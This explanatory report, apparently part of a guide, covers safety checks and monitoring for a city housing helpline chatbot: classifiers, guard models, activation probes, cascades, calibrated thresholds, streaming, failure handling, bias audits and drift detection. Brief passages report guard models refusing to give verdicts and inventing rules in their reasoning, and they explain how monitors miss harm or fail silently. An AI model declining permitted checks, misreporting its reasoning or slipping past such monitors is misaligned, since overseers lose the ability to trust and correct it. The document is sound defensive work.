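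A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People or other models label thousands of texts as allowed or forbidden, and training adjusts the classifier's weights until it scores forbidden texts high and the rest low. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy. It infers the rules from what the forbidden examples have in common. If all the examples of dangerous advice concern medicines, it may miss the danger in a reply about an alarm. The classifier is quick and cheap to run, but the city would have to collect and label the examples and retrain it whenever the policy changed.

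Classifiers have become larger and better at judging meaning. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe one they built from a language model at the AI company Reflection. They measured how well they could detect violations of their policy from each of the model's 32 layers (the successive stages of its computation), and found that the 18th worked better than the last. So they removed the final 14 layers, along with the part that generates text, and trained the rest to give 14 scores at once, one for each category of harm. The seven guard and general-purpose models they compared it with used about 2 to 14 times as much computation per item.

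The labels limit what any classifier can learn. Ovalle and colleagues took the labels for about 60,000 of the training records from a jury of language models. In a check against three human annotators, the jury's labels matched the human majority on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The classifier learns some of the jury's mistakes during training. It is also intended only for English, so it can't be the only check on a helpline where tenants write in Somali.

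### Guard models with built-in categories

Other guards can still generate text, and they give their verdict in words. *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes how Meta's guard of the same name does this. The software puts the user's message, and the reply if there is one, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crime to the abuse of tools that run code. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

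Because the verdict is a predicted token, the software can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. The guard described in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses this to give a verdict and a confidence score with the first token. It saves time by writing an explanation only if the operator wants one.

The current version of Meta's guard is Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and classifies images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases between safe and unsafe, and the deployer can choose to treat these as either. IBM's Granite Guardian has moved away from fixed categories. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis tested, checks text against criteria that the deployer writes.

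A guard with built-in categories needs no examples from the city and works from the first day, but it applies its developer's idea of harm. YuFeng-XGuard has 28 categories. The one closest to the battery advice is on physical health. It covers self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous challenges and unsafe medical advice, and a reply about an alarm fits none of these well.

Operators of YuFeng-XGuard's larger version can add or change categories through instructions in the prompt. The same approach fails with some other guards. Qwen3Guard keeps using its own categories even when the prompt contains a different policy, according to *AdaGuard* (2026). *SingGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to guards often learning to associate surface features of a text with a fixed label, an association that a new policy in the prompt does not remove. SingGuard's developers trained their guard on the same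 texts under different policies, changing the correct label to match each policy.

### Guard models that read the deployer's policy

The best-documented guard of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. It takes a policy and the text to judge, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict in whatever format the policy specifies. Anyone can download it, in a 120b or a smaller 20b version, and run it on their own servers, so the city would not have to send tenants' messages to another company.

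OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Training rewarded the model when its verdict on a text matched that of human experts. The model learned to apply policies in general, so an operator can change the policy by editing a page of text.

The user guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. The helpline's definitions would list smoke and carbon monoxide alarms as safety devices. Its criteria would state whether advice to press the silence button counts as disabling an alarm. The examples would include a harmless reply about fitting a new battery. The guide warns against words such as "usually" and advises sending ambiguous cases to a person. OpenAI's early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the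 model can handle about 10,000.

Accuracy drops when the model has to apply several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counted an answer as right only if the verdicts under all the policies were right. By this measure, the larger version was right on 46.3% of texts. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI built it scored 32.5%, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these scores. If the test had used five policies and the errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would have produced about the same score as the larger version's.

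Longer rule sets with exceptions are harder still. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,000 conversations, each with its own policy, and asked which rules the conversation broke. With an average of 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases. Adding exceptions and conditional rules, which raised the average to 29 rules, cut that share to 2.0%. The researchers then had the guard judge one rule at a time, with the related exceptions already sorted for it, and combined the verdicts. This produced the right set in 46.5% of cases with independent rules and 42.3% with exceptions. The guard could apply most rules but could not keep track of how they interacted. It would be better for the city to write short, separate rules and pay for several calls to check them.

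Zhang and colleagues also found that models often react to words without accounting for who is speaking or whether the sentence is negated. Even GPT-5.5, the best model overall in their test, sometimes treated a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view. On the helpline, a guard with this fault might block the warning "never take the battery out".

OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's written reasoning makes it too slow and expensive to run on everything. The reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that do not match the policy. An officer can use the reasoning to find unclear wording in the policy, but it does not prove that the verdict is right.

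In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for products used by teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Other developers have since released their own guards that read a policy, including AdaGuard and Mistral's Shieldstral. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows how Shieldstral works on posts from the social network Bluesky. The software runs Shieldstral ten times on each post, once for each type of harm in the policy, and each run produces a score. If all ten scores are below 0.5, the post stays up. Otherwise it receives the label with the highest score.

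### Probes inside the main model

All the checks so far read text. A probe instead reads the main model's activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token on the way to its reply. In the simplest version, training finds a list of weights w that separates harmful from harmless examples. The probe multiplies these weights by the activations xⱼ of each token and averages the results over all n tokens:

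score = (1/n) × Σⱼ (w · xⱼ)

The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only this small calculation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested probes with less than 0.2% as many weights as the model they monitored. It reported F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three sets of harmful content, but for only one model. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect attempts at cybercrime. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the best probes detected these attempts about as well as a separate Gemini 2.5 model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

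Because the formula averages the scores of all tokens, a probe can miss a few high-scoring tokens in a long text. Suppose ten tokens in a message each score 8 and all the others score −1. If the message has 50 tokens, the average is 0.8, which is above a threshold of zero. If it has 5,000 tokens, the average is −0.98, and the probe doesn't flag the message. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. They got better results from designs that use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average within a short window, instead of the average over all tokens.

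Probes, like word lists, can flag harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts. For example, a probe could flag a tenant's question about how to kill mould.

A more basic obstacle for the city is that a probe needs access to the model's activations, and a deployer that rents its model usually receives only its text output. Such a deployer can use a probe only if the provider runs one for it.

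### Checks against source documents

Some guardrails check whether a reply agrees with its source documents, whether or not the reply is harmful. Typically, the reply is split into separate claims, and a model judges whether the retrieved passages support each one. Granite Guardian 4.1 can do this kind of check because it is instructed to consider documents as well as the conversation. The passages have to be processed again for the check, so longer passages require more computation.

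This check would catch an invented repair deadline or a wrong rule about deposits. But it would pass the battery advice, which follows a page of the manual that is correct but doesn't apply to a flat with a faulty boiler. If the search had missed the page on carbon monoxide, the check might also flag the right reply, because no retrieved passage would support telling the tenant to leave the flat. The city therefore needs both this check and one for harm, and a verdict of "unsupported" should not be enough to block an emergency instruction.

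### Cascades

The more accurate checks tend to cost more, and most messages don't need them. A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and sends only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap check costs 1% of the computing that a reply needs and sends 5% of traffic to a check that costs 40%. The total is

1% + 5% × 40% = 3%

of the cost of a reply, against 40% for running the expensive check on everything.

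A cascade saves computing by running the more demanding check only on items that a lighter first check flags, but it misses any harmful item the first check doesn't flag. If the first check flags 95% of harmful items and the second recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The first check should therefore have high recall, even if most of what it flags is harmless. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to select content for Safety Reasoner to assess. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some of the company's launches.

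A cascade can also make flags more reliable. In the earlier example with 2 harmful messages in 1,000, a single check had a precision of about 3%. If a second check wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages it receives, precision rises to about 42%. This estimate is optimistic, because the harmless messages that the first check wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average to classify.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. Their software lets through messages that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and calls a language model only for those in between. One such cascade did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A cheap check can thus improve the results of an expensive one if the two make different mistakes. However, Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*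 that guards and the models they protect tend to miss the same requests, and that stacking checks recovers few of them.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Every scoring check needs a threshold, and the developer's default is only a starting point. Ovalle and colleagues advise deployers to set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false-positive rates in use may differ from those in tests. The probe study that found false alarms on harmless prompts also found that a threshold set on one collection of texts did not carry over to another.

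*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a target. The monitor receives a score after each step of a conversation, such as each reply. A high score means the conversation looks safe, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes this monitor more sensitive, whereas it would make a check that scores harm less sensitive.

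To calibrate the monitor, the city collects n conversations that officers have judged to be safe. For each possible threshold, it counts how many of them would have set off an alarm at any step. It then takes the highest threshold that satisfies a rule from a method called conformal risk control:

n/(n + 1) × observed false-alarm rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 safe conversations, k false alarms give an observed rate of k/999, and the left side becomes (k + 1)/1,000. For a target of 1%, k can therefore be at most 9. The city can take the lowest score from each conversation, sort the 999 scores and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest. If no scores are tied, exactly nine conversations fall below it.

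The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next conversation. In the worst case, it too sets off a false alarm, which makes ten in 1,000. If the new conversation is of the same kind as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the ten, so its chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. With fewer than 99 safe conversations, the city has too little data for any threshold to qualify, because 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 1%, even if none of them set off an alarm.

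The guarantee holds only if the calibration conversations resemble live traffic, so a threshold set in August may give far more false alarms in January. As with the tests, the city would have to repeat the calibration after changing the model or the system prompt, and also after changing the guard.

Even under the right conditions, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the city might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a true rate above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that keeps the rate below the target for all but a small, chosen share of these sets. This rule is a better choice where exceeding the target would have serious consequences, but it flags less and usually needs more data.

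For a given limit on false alarms, the number of harmful conversations the monitor catches depends on the score it uses, and the researchers conclude that a monitor is only as good as that score. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful replies in one collection using scores from a small model trained to detect harm token by token. In another collection, using Llama Guard's scores, it caught fewer than 80%. The choice of score also mattered in a test on mathematics, with false alarms limited to about 30%. Scores from a model trained to judge each step of a solution caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the main model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught only about half.

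The score must also have enough gradations. Ovalle and colleagues found that guards which reason before answering tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Many harmless and harmful items then have almost the same score, so a threshold that limits false alarms also lets many violations through.

The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms. The city would calibrate on conversations that officers had judged harmful and cap the share that set off no alarm. This would suit the helpline's messages about gas better than a cap on false alarms, but a target of 1% would again require at least 99 examples, all of them harmful, and a new helpline may have none.

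### Streaming replies

Chat assistants usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so the tenant may have read the advice about the battery before any check of the finished reply begins. Artificial Analysis notes that output checks may require the software to hold text back. If the software holds back the whole reply, the tenant sees nothing until both the model and the guard have finished.

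A compromise is to check each sentence of the reply before releasing it. This would stop "Take the battery out" before it appeared, but the guard would have to assess the sentence without the rest of the reply. It might block a harmless reply whose next sentence was "Put a new one in straight away", or pass a sentence that becomes dangerous only in combination with a later one.

Checking after every token can stop a harmful reply earlier but raises more false alarms, and a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on probes for streamed output, reduces these false alarms by smoothing the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one high score does not stop the reply.

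OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user sees the output, and steps in afterwards if necessary. This keeps the service fast and suits content that the software can withdraw without much harm. A tenant who has taken the battery out of an alarm and gone to bed may not see a correction that arrives a minute later. For messages about gas and alarms, the city should hold back the whole reply until the check is finished, even though this is slower.

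### When the guard fails

A guard can crash, time out or return an answer that the surrounding program cannot read, so the city must decide in advance what the helpline should do when this happens. The helpline can fail open, which means it sends the unchecked reply, or fail closed, which means it sends a fixed text and perhaps a telephone number. Failing open is reasonable for a question about office hours, but the helpline should fail closed for messages about gas and for any action that is hard to reverse.

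Guard models can also refuse to give a verdict. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard refused in 0.5% of cases and the smaller one in 4.0%. At 200,000 messages a year, that would leave 1,000 or 8,000 replies unchecked. The test conversations were more sensitive than most messages to a landlord, so the helpline would probably see fewer refusals. But if refusals occur mainly on sensitive messages, failing open (sending the reply unchecked) would remove the check where the city needs it most.

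Silent failures are more dangerous than crashes. If an update makes the guard write "Unsafe" with a capital letter, but the surrounding software checks only for "unsafe" and treats everything else as safe, nothing gets blocked. The guard still answers every call on time, so no error alert goes off. The city can protect itself by treating any unexpected answer as a failure and by sending the guard a known harmful reply every hour to check that the guard still flags it.

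### Trial running without blocking

Before a new guard blocks anything, the city can run it in shadow mode, where it classifies real traffic but only logs the results. OpenAI's guide recommends a similar trial for a new or revised policy, to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples.

In two weeks, the helpline would handle about 7,700 messages. Suppose the guard flags 400 of the replies, and officers read them all and find 12 harmful ones. Precision is 3%, and the city can use the 388 false alarms to see which parts of the policy to rewrite. Recall is much harder to measure. If the officers also read 1,000 randomly chosen replies that the guard did not flag and find nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule, or about 22 harmful replies among the 7,300 unflagged ones. The guard's recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 100%.

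During a trial in which the new guard only flags replies, harmful ones still reach tenants unless something else stops them. The city should therefore leave its existing checks switched on and have officers read the guard's flags on the same day. The city also cannot learn from such a trial whether tenants call the number, rephrase the question or give up when the helpline withholds an answer. To find out, it has to let the guard block replies for a small share of tenants and track what those tenants do.

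## How systems in use are monitored

A guard that did well in an autumn trial may do badly by January, and the city can't detect this from the guard's own verdicts. The city therefore has to monitor the helpline for as long as it runs. The software records each conversation, people label a sample, and staff calculate a few numbers from the labels. If a number moves too far, someone changes or stops part of the system, and the conversations that revealed the problem become test cases for the next version.

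### Records, samples and labels

If a tenant complains in March about a reply from January, an engineer has to reconstruct how the system produced it. The record needs to include the tenant's message, the passages the search found, the versions of the model, system prompt and policy, and the temperature setting. It also needs the guard's score and any draft it blocked, because engineers cannot detect over-refusal from sent replies alone. For repair requests, the city should add the urgency score and what the repair engineer later found in the flat.

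These pieces often sit in separate systems from separate suppliers. Without a shared conversation number, nobody can match an urgency score of 3 with the gas leak that an engineer found two days later. The messages also contain names, illnesses and family quarrels. The city can remove names and telephone numbers before reviewers see a conversation, and delete the text after a fixed period. But it should keep the scores for longer, because comparing communities may take several winters of data.

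Officers might have time to read 500 of the 16,600 messages in a month. A purely random 500 would include only about 18 of the 600 messages that mention gas or an alarm. Suppose they instead read 300 of those 600 and 200 of the other 16,000, and find 30 poor replies in the first group and 4 in the second. The combined rate of 34 in 500, or 6.8%, overstates the rate for the month because the sample contains a disproportionate number of gas and alarm messages, which had more poor replies. Each message read in the first group represents two, and each in the second represents 80, so the estimate for the whole month is 30 × 2 + 4 × 80 = 380 poor replies, or 2.3%.

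Complaints reveal cases that a sample would miss, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how often problems occur. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, unless they are unhappy.

Housing officers label the sampled replies against the written policy, and a gas engineer decides the technical cases. Two officers should label some of the same replies without seeing each other's labels. If they often disagree about the alarm's silence button, the policy needs a clearer rule, and any recall figure based on their labels is doubtful. A language model acting as a judge can label every conversation cheaply, but the city also has to measure the judge's errors.

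### Alarms and the authority to act

Suppose that after the city rewrites its policy, the guard flags 0.6% of drafts, an average of 3.3 a day. If flags arrive independently and at a steady rate, an alarm set at eight flags a day would go off by chance about seven times a year, and an alarm set at ten would go off less than once a year. Too few flags can also be a bad sign. Three days without any would happen by chance about once in 20,000 three-day periods, so a broken guard is the more likely explanation.

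The city might use these limits:

| What staff track | How often | What sets off an alarm | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that the guard flags | Daily | Ten or more in a day, or none for three days | The engineer on duty inspects the guard |
| Replies to a fixed set of test messages | Daily | A safe reply has become unsafe | The engineer restores the previous version |
| Harmful replies in the labelled sample | Weekly | One dangerous reply about gas or alarms | The officer on duty switches such messages to a fixed text |
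| Harmless drafts that the guard blocked | Weekly | A rise that chance is unlikely to explain | The policy's owner revises the wording |
| Urgency scores by community | Quarterly | A gap that chance is unlikely to explain | The head of repairs has staff rank requests instead |

The overnight duty officer should be able to switch gas messages to the fixed text without asking anyone, because doing so is safe and easy to reverse. Turning the model's answers back on should require a second person's approval. Many organisations have not settled rules like these. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what plan applied after a monitor found an anomaly, and asked who could act on it.

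### Healthy service alerts, bad content

Any event in the table can occur without affecting response times or error counts, though a broken guard is more likely than the others to affect them. In *Catching One in Five*, for example, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an ordering assistant that their own company makes for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic check passes or fails the assistant's conversations, and it fails one only if the software crashes, gives no response or breaks a fixed rule. The check failed none of 100 generated conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The assistant's known faults included adding items that nobody had ordered and failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

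A language model also judged the conversations and flagged many of these faults. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it scored 113 of 114 notes about orders and confirmations under brand voice. Nobody had connected those scores to the pass-or-fail check. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check failed 121, all because the assistant had not responded. The percentages come from one company's product and simulated customers and may not hold elsewhere, but a city could easily make the same mistake by paying for a judge whose scores cannot trigger an alert.

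The monitor can also stop working without an error message. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models to score prompts with a limit of 16 tokens per answer. None gave a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the surrounding software records an empty answer as a default score, the chart will look normal despite the failure.

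### Estimating the true rate of harm

The share of drafts that a guard flags is not the share that are harmful. Flags come from the harmful drafts it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags. If p is the true share of harmful drafts and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, then

flag rate = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

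*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with recall and specificity estimated from items labelled by people.

Suppose the city's guard has a recall of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.995, and flags 0.6% of drafts. The estimated share of harmful drafts is then 0.001/0.835, or about 0.12%, which is about 240 of the 200,000 drafts a year. When harm is this rare, a tiny error in the specificity changes the estimate greatly. If the specificity is really 0.994, the estimate falls to zero, and if it is 0.996, the estimate doubles to 0.24%, or about 480 drafts.

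Officers would have to label about 76,000 harmless drafts to measure specificity precisely enough, which here means to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence. Calibration sets are usually far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs. It was right on 91 of the 94 that were not similar. One more mistake would have lowered its specificity by about a percentage point, ten times the difference that separates 240 harmful drafts from none on the helpline. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by recomputing their estimate 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates. They also needed a smaller correction, because similar pairs were much more common in their data than harmful drafts are on the helpline.

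*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the estimate becomes unstable when its denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is small. For a judge with a recall of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.75, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 20 points. The check on the coffee assistant flagged none of the 100 conversations, so its recall was 0 and its specificity was 1. The formula then gives 0/0, and the number of defects cannot be calculated from the flag rate.

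The city would do better to keep labelling drafts from both sides of the threshold, as in the guard's trial run. The guard flags 1,200 drafts a year, few enough for officers to read them all. Officers also read 500 randomly chosen unflagged drafts a month, or 6,000 a year. Suppose they find 200 harmful drafts among the flagged ones and none in the unflagged sample. By the 3/n rule, at most 0.05% of unflagged drafts are harmful, or about 100 of 198,800. The year's total of harmful drafts is then between 200 and 300, or 0.10% to 0.15% of all drafts, and the guard's recall is at least two-thirds.

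If the officers had read only the flagged drafts, they would still have found the 200, but they could not have told whether there were 200 in total or 2,000. The reading also has to continue every month, because last winter's recall may not hold for this winter's messages.

### Monitoring for bias

The city can check the ranking for bias by comparing how often requests from different communities receive a high urgency score. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as selection, a community's selection rate is the share of its requests with such a score. The best-known benchmark for comparing these rates is the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination.

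Selection rates of 50% and 45% pass the rule, because 45 is 90% of 50. Yet if the faults and buildings are comparable, 50 of every 1,000 reports from the second community miss out on a high score for no good reason. The earlier figure of about 1,560 cases per group for detecting such a gap comes from the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of cases per group, p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real gap).

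The rule is also unreliable for small samples. If two communities each send 20 reports and the true selection rate is 50% for both, about 46% of comparisons will fail the four-fifths rule by chance alone. The city should therefore report the gap with its margin of error, and decide in advance which groups and faults it will compare. If it makes 20 comparisons a quarter at 5% significance, it should expect one false alarm each quarter even if the ranking is fair.

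The rule's legal standing has weakened. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The federal personnel office then removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis, a law firm that expects little practical effect on private employers. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, planned to rescind its part too, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change projected to take effect in January 2027. An employer can still be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.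 The rule's calculation stays the same despite these legal changes, and the Guidelines never covered repair queues.

Replaying logged requests avoids the problem of comparing unlike cases. Engineers take a real repair request, change only the tenant's name, and have a separate copy of the system score both versions without filing a job. Suppose they do this for 500 requests. In 55 pairs, one version scores high and the other low, and in 40 of those the name from the majority community gets the higher score. If the name had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about once in 1,000 trials. The net difference is 25 in 500, or five percentage points. Detecting the same gap between separate groups took 1,560 cases per group, but about 340 requests would have been enough here for 80% power, because each request is compared with an altered copy of itself.

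Since the software draws its output at random, some scores will change even when the name does not. The engineers should also replay requests twice with the same name to see how often that happens. The test finds only the effect of the name. If the ranking favours fluent English, or the manuals describe faults in new buildings better than faults in old ones, the two versions will score alike and the bias will remain.

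### When group membership is unknown

A landlord often does not know its tenants' ethnic background, and data protection law may limit what it can collect. Replay does not need this data, which is a good reason to start there. To monitor waiting times and other real outcomes, the city can ask a sample of tenants to volunteer their background and have a separate statistics team hold the answers, so that neither the assistant nor the repairs staff can see them. However, tenants who decline may differ from those who answer.

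It could also compare neighbourhoods using census figures, or guess membership from names. Guessing makes gaps look smaller. Suppose 80% of the tenants whom a name-matching program places in community A belong to it, and 90% of those whom it places in community B belong to B. Everyone else is in the other community. The measured gap is then

0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7

times the true one, so a real gap of 10 points shows up as 7, and detecting it takes about twice as many cases. The calculation assumes that the program's mistakes have nothing to do with urgency scores. That is doubtful if the model reacts to names, since a tenant with an unusual name for her community may be both misplaced by the program and treated differently by the model. In that case the measured gap can even be too large.

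Language is easier to observe than ethnicity, so the city can instead compare how often the guard blocks harmless replies in Somali and in English. This comparison will miss tenants from Somali families who write in English.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in the users' requests, the model or the policy that makes earlier measurements unreliable. The fixed set of daily test messages can reveal a change in the model. After a policy change, officers can relabel an old sample to see which verdicts differ. Changes in what tenants write are harder to detect, because the labels that would show a loss of accuracy arrive late or never. Two methods from 2026 look for signs of drift in unlabelled traffic.

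Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor a guard by estimating how often its verdicts are wrong. Their method has five steps:

1. The guard labels a request and its reply as safe or unsafe.
2. A probe reads the guard's activations and estimates the probability that the verdict is wrong under the deployer's policy. Safe and unsafe verdicts have separate probes, because a safe verdict can be wrong only by missing harm and an unsafe one only by blocking something harmless.
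3. If the verdict is more likely wrong than right, the software reverses it.
4. The monitor counts verdicts with a low estimated chance of being right, and raises an alarm if they stay above their normal rate.
5. After an alarm, people label 300 fresh cases, and engineers refit the probes and test them on 300 others. If recall and over-refusal are no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift, the new probes go into use. If four rounds of labelling fail, engineers retrain the guard.

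The alarm uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which in its simplest form is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is 1 for a doubtful verdict and 0 for any other, and k is slightly above the normal share of doubtful verdicts. If 2% are normally doubtful and k is 0.03, the sum tends to fall back to zero. If the share rises to 6%, the sum grows by 0.03 per message on average and passes an alarm level of 5 after roughly 170 messages. Small excesses that would look like noise on any one day add up.

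Step 3 improved the guards even before any drift. On one collection of conversations, it raised agreement between Llama Guard 3 and the policy from 86% to 93%, and the reversals caught 70% of the unsafe items that the guard had missed. However, the false-positive rate also rose from 4.9% to 8.0%.

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu took recorded traffic and mixed in a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on, gradually raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten for each of ten categories, at a median share of 11.5%. By then about 7,300 items had passed, which the helpline would take about 13 days to receive, and roughly 420 of them were from the new category. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no change.

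The refitted probes met the required standard in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels per episode. They had higher recall than the old probes in only 44 of those 79, so "repair" overstates some of the results. The drift was artificial, the texts were single exchanges in English, and GPT-5-Nano supplied most of the reference labels. The monitor can also become less sensitive to harm. When the researchers introduced several new categories one after another and added each to the normal traffic used for comparison, two later categories set off no alarm.

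Leong's method needs only the guard's scores, so it would also work with a rented guard that reports them. Engineers save 100 or 200 scores from normal traffic as a reference. The software then compares them continually with the same number of recent scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance:

D = maxₓ |share of recent scores ≤ x − share of reference scores ≤ x|

If 90% of the reference scores are at most 0.2 but only 60% of the recent scores are, D is at least 0.30. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of normal traffic, recorded the largest D in each, and chose a level above 97% of those values.

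The main test used 800 streams that switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, with four classifiers and five kinds of new text. Every stream eventually set off an alarm. Leong counts 86.8% as valid detections, because in the others an alarm came before the switch or also went off in a matching stream that had no switch. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Such a sudden change is easy to detect, but in a simulation where new material made up 12% of the traffic, the monitor detected only 55% of the changes, after about 1,400 prompts on average.

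The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a harmless mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating on the same mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The helpline would likewise need reference scores from both winter and summer, because otherwise the first cold week would trigger a false alarm.

Leong's test measures whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A rush of boiler messages can change the scores without making the guard less accurate. If tenants begin to describe a new kind of alarm that the guard always scores as harmless, its accuracy can fall with hardly any change in the scores. The number of blocked replies has the same weakness, as Sandoval and Topcu note, because it leaves out harmful replies that the guard misses. It therefore makes sense to label more conversations on the day of a drift alarm, without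 cutting back on days when there is none.

### What practitioners say is missing

The widest survey of these problems is NIST AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026. The agency held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal staff at one, 26 outside specialists at another and 157 people at the largest. About 200 outside experts took part in all. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring. Applied to the helpline, they look like this:

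| Category | Question | Example on the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of harmful replies in the labelled sample |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for its users? | Whether tenants understand the advice and know that a machine wrote it |
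| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to open another tenant's file |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether staff delete old conversations on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether repairs and health improve in every community |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Participants wanted to know what kinds of people were using a system, such as children or doctors, without collecting identifying data. They also asked how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system. For example, a tenant who has had ten good answers from the helpline may stop checking later ones.

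The most general gap is the lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants often did not know what to measure, which products to trust or how much a metric could change before someone should intervene. Guidance is hard to write because the right measures depend on how the system is used. For example, missed carbon monoxide warnings may be important to track in one system but irrelevant to another that sorts invoices.

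Logs are another weak point because different parts of a system may run on different companies' servers and keep separate records. Combining the records makes investigations easier but increases the risk to privacy. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. Contracts and privacy law may also prevent a deployer from sharing its logs with the model's developer, leaving the developer unable to see how its model fails in use.

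Human review is hard to expand as traffic grows. A helpline that expands from one city to ten needs ten times as many officers to read the same share of conversations, and participants also reported difficulty in finding and training qualified staff. Automatic judges are an obvious alternative, but they need to be checked against correct labels, which Rao and colleagues found are often late, costly or unavailable. The random sample eases the problem because the precision of an estimated rate depends mainly on the number of items labelled and hardly at all on the total traffic. Ten cities with the same policy and system could share one sample for overall rates, but comparisons between cities or communities would still need enough cases from each.

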